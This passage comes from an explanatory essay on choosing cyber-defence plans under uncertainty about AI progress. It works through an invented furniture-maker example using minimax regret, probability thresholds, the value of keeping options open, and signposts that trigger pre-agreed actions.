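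There are few published applications to cyber security. *Prescriptive Analytics-based Robust Decision-making Model for Cyber Disaster Risk Reduction* (Ponnoly, Puthenveetil and D'Urso, 2024), a five-page conference paper, proposes one. The closest work on AI, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), is about governments. It points out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which occurred with COVID-19.

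Mengesha and colleagues instead ask which government abilities would help in many different AI crises, including cyberattacks. They combined three two-way distinctions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, to get eight scenarios for each of four kinds of crisis. They rated each ability in each scenario, then ranked the abilities in several ways, including by the number of scenarios in which an ability would help without backfiring badly and by the number in which it would be decisive.

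Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the rule about decisive effects, under which mobilising institutions counted as decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a model already in use. If most rules do agree, a government could start preparing before it decides how cautious to be. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and it treats the ranking as tentative.

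### An invented example with three plans

Suppose the furniture maker has three plans and considers three futures: slow AI progress, fast progress with defenders keeping pace, and fast progress with attackers ahead. The figures are invented and show the total yearly cost of security spending and losses from attacks, in units of £100,000.

| Plan | Slow progress | Fast, defenders keep pace | Fast, attackers ahead | Largest regret |
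|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and more alerts | 2 | 6 | 20 | 11 |
| Less exposure, least privilege and tested recovery | 3 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Rebuilding on isolated, verified systems | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that actually arrives:

regret = cost of the chosen plan − cost of the cheapest plan in that future

If attackers get ahead, for example, the patching plan costs 20 and the cheapest plan costs 9, so the patching plan's regret is 11. Following the minimax regret rule means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, here the second plan. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used the same rule to compare climate policies across 100 versions of an economic model.

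A more cautious rule is to choose the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, which here is the isolated systems. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) says this kind of rule is often too conservative. The example illustrates the problem, because isolation costs 2 less than the second plan if attackers get ahead but 5 more if progress is slow.

The company can also work out which probabilities would change its choice. Suppose only the first and third futures are possible, and the third has probability q. The expected costs of the three plans, in order, are

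2 + 18q, 3 + 8q and 8 + q

The second plan is cheapest whenever q is between 10 per cent and about 71 per cent. A director who puts the chance that attackers get ahead at 15 per cent can therefore agree on this plan with one who puts it at 60 per cent. If the middle future is also possible, both limits fall. The upper limit stays at or above 60 per cent, and the lower limit disappears once the middle future has a probability of at least one half.

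The directors will probably find this range more useful than the regret figures, because they can discuss whether anything justifies a probability outside it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can repair the broken conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. The methods can do this only where one plan suits people with quite different expectations. If the second plan had cost 16 when attackers were ahead, the range would have narrowed to between 20 and about 42 per cent, and the two directors would still disagree.

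### How the list of futures can decide the answer

The minimax regret rule ignores how likely each future is, so adding one extreme future can change the result. Suppose someone adds a fourth future in which the three plans cost 30, 17 and 10. The second plan's largest regret rises to 7, while that of the isolated systems stays at 6, so the rule now favours isolation, even if the chance of the fourth future is one in a million. If the company instead compares expected costs and treats the other three futures as equally likely, isolation is cheapest only when the probability of the fourth is above about 22 per cent.

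The choice also depends on which plans are on the list. If we return to the three futures and add an expensive insurance contract with net costs of 14, 14 and 4, the rule would not choose the contract, because its largest regret is 12. But the contract reduces the lowest cost in the third future from 9 to 4, which raises the second plan's largest regret to 7. Isolation's largest regret is still 6, so the rule chooses isolation again, even though the costs of isolation and the second plan have not changed.

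Real scenario lists can be badly skewed. Mengesha and colleagues cite the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The abilities that planners derived from them were skewed the same way. The team proposes declaring the main distinctions in advance and including a scenario for every combination of them, which at least lets others see what is missing.

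The choice of scenarios may sometimes matter less than it seems to. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, tested different ways of choosing scenarios in a water-planning case. The choice changed how robust each option appeared but had relatively little effect on how the options ranked. A company should not assume the same holds for cyber defence, because attackers look for the weakest point in a plan. It can check by adding and removing scenarios and reporting whether its choice of measures changes.

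Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether choosing plans for their robustness implicitly relies on probabilities. To say that a plan does well in a wide range of futures, we need a measure of how wide the range is, and such a measure behaves much like a probability. In the example, two of the three futures involve fast progress, so anyone who counts futures gives fast progress twice the weight of slow progress, perhaps without meaning to. They suggest that this worry may have an answer.

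They also use approval voting, where each voter can support several candidates, to explain why a planner should accept a plan that is good enough in many futures rather than look for the best one. If each future is a voter who approves every plan with a regret of 2 or less, the second plan gets three votes, patching gets two and isolation gets one. If each voter could support only the cheapest plan, all three would tie. The result also depends on the cut-off, because the first two plans tie when the limit is 1.

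None of these rules covers a future that nobody has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a plan which copes with every foreseen future is also more likely to survive an unforeseen one, but they are not sure they would endorse it.

Measures that help in every future are often called "no-regret", but they still use resources. Mengesha and colleagues apply a version of this rule that covers whether an ability is applicable, effective and reasonably free of side effects, but not how much of the budget it would use. Suppose the furniture maker's four IT staff have 880 working days a year in total, of which routine work takes 700. Removing old permissions would take 90 days, an inventory 60, passkeys 50 and recovery rehearsals 40. All four are worth doing in any of the futures, but they need 240 days and the staff have 180. The company therefore has to set priorities, and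 it will regret whatever it postpones if an attacker uses that gap.

### Paying to keep a choice open

A company can start with one plan and pay to make a later change quicker, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes earlier research that treats security investment as this kind of option. That research also shows how better information can reduce the tendency to postpone spending.

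The invented example now covers five years, and whichever future arrives is assumed to last throughout. The company starts with the second plan and pays an extra 0.5 a year to prepare for isolated systems. The money covers a finished design, a contract with a supplier and training for two employees. If attackers get ahead, the company switches to isolated systems after one year, at a one-off cost of 2.

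| Plan over five years | Slow progress | Fast, defenders keep pace | Fast, attackers ahead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and more alerts | 10 | 30 | 100 | 55 |
| Less exposure, least privilege and tested recovery | 15 | 25 | 55 | 10 |
| Isolated, verified systems | 40 | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Second plan, prepared to switch | 17.5 | 27.5 | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The flexible plan has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the cheapest plan in any future. That advantage depends on switching in time. If the company completes the switch only after three years, the regret when attackers get ahead rises from 4.5 to 9.5, which is barely better than the second plan without the option. If the switch takes four years, the regret is 12, and the company would have done better not to buy the option.

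Switching by mistake is even more expensive. If progress is slow but the company misreads the signs and switches after a year, its five-year cost is 37.5 and its regret is 27.5. It should therefore require strong evidence before making a change this large, and act on weaker evidence only for steps it can easily reverse.

Some measures are useful only if they start early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, but warns that many preparations may not mature in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. If an attacker may arrive within a year, the option to build a defence that takes two years is of little use.

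### Signposts and the actions they trigger

A signpost is an observable event, agreed in advance, that triggers a change of plan. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment depended on gas prices holding up. European countries had informally agreed to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35 per cent of their markets, and Shell's planners worried that better relations with the Soviet Union would end the agreement. Shell therefore had reason to watch for political change in Moscow as well as changes in the gas price.

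A good signpost is clear and hard to fake. A software vendor's claim that attacks have "exploded" is neither. A developer's announcement about its own model may be partly marketing, so an independent test is better. Even honest reports can be unclear at first, as the early attributions in the PHP2Shell case showed, so the company might require two independent confirmations before it acts.

The signpost also has to appear early enough to leave time to act. Suppose isolating the most important systems takes nine months. If the company waits until an open-weight model can break into a well-run network, criminals will have such a model for those nine months. If it starts when a closed model first succeeds, it will still finish about three months late, because open-weight models take roughly half a year to catch up. To close that gap, it can act on an earlier sign or prepare in advance so that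 the work takes only six months. A break-in at the company itself is the clearest sign, but it comes too late.

The thresholds below are illustrative, and a company would adjust them to its own equipment and budget.

| Signpost | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a patch to the first documented break-in on an ordinary system | Under 24 hours for three widely used products in a year | Move remaining internet-facing systems behind a login gateway, and disconnect any that stay unpatched for 12 hours |
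| The next version of AISI's Zero Energy range, with current patches and the router repaired | The best model succeeds in more than half of its runs from an ordinary foothold | Begin the prepared switch to isolated systems |
| Independent trials on networks with active monitoring | Models usually reach their goal before a distinctive alarm | Let software disconnect more kinds of machine, and move money from detection to recovery |
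| The company's own response exercise | Containment takes more than half the time between the first alarm and serious damage | Pay for cover at all hours, with authority to disconnect systems |
| A full restoration from backup | It fails, or takes more than three days | Pause other security projects until a rehearsal succeeds |
| Official advice on cryptography | An agency withdraws approval from an algorithm the company uses | Replace it on exposed systems within 30 days |
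| AISI's hardest unsolved ranges | No new model makes clear progress for a year | Stop paying to prepare for isolated systems, and use the money to replace old software |

The last row matters because a plan that can only become stricter will waste money if progress slows. A year without progress is weak evidence that progress has stopped, so the action in that row is to end a yearly payment and leave existing protections in place.

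Outside tests may be the hardest of these signposts to maintain. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI performs offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking changes over time. A test also stops being useful once models pass it easily, which had happened with some of AISI's tasks by spring 2026. The company should therefore replace a signpost when its test becomes too easy, and should get its warnings from more than one laboratory.

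AI developers already use a version of this method. They make if-then commitments to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues object that the published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. The furniture maker has fewer people to convince, but its directors may still disagree about whether a threshold has been met, which is a reason to write it as a number.

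Different organisations' plans can also conflict. For example, the furniture maker might plan to restore its order system in the cloud after an attack, while its cloud provider plans to suspend new customers' servers during the same emergency. Neither company would discover the conflict by improving its own plan. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file what they intend to do in given scenarios.

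Mengesha also warns that signposts cost money to maintain. False alarms make people lose confidence in them, missed signals let harm build up, and without steady funding the monitoring becomes occasional. The furniture maker could reasonably assign the seven signposts to one employee for a day each month. It should also approve funding for each action in advance, because a budget dispute after the signpost appears would use up the time the warning was meant to provide.
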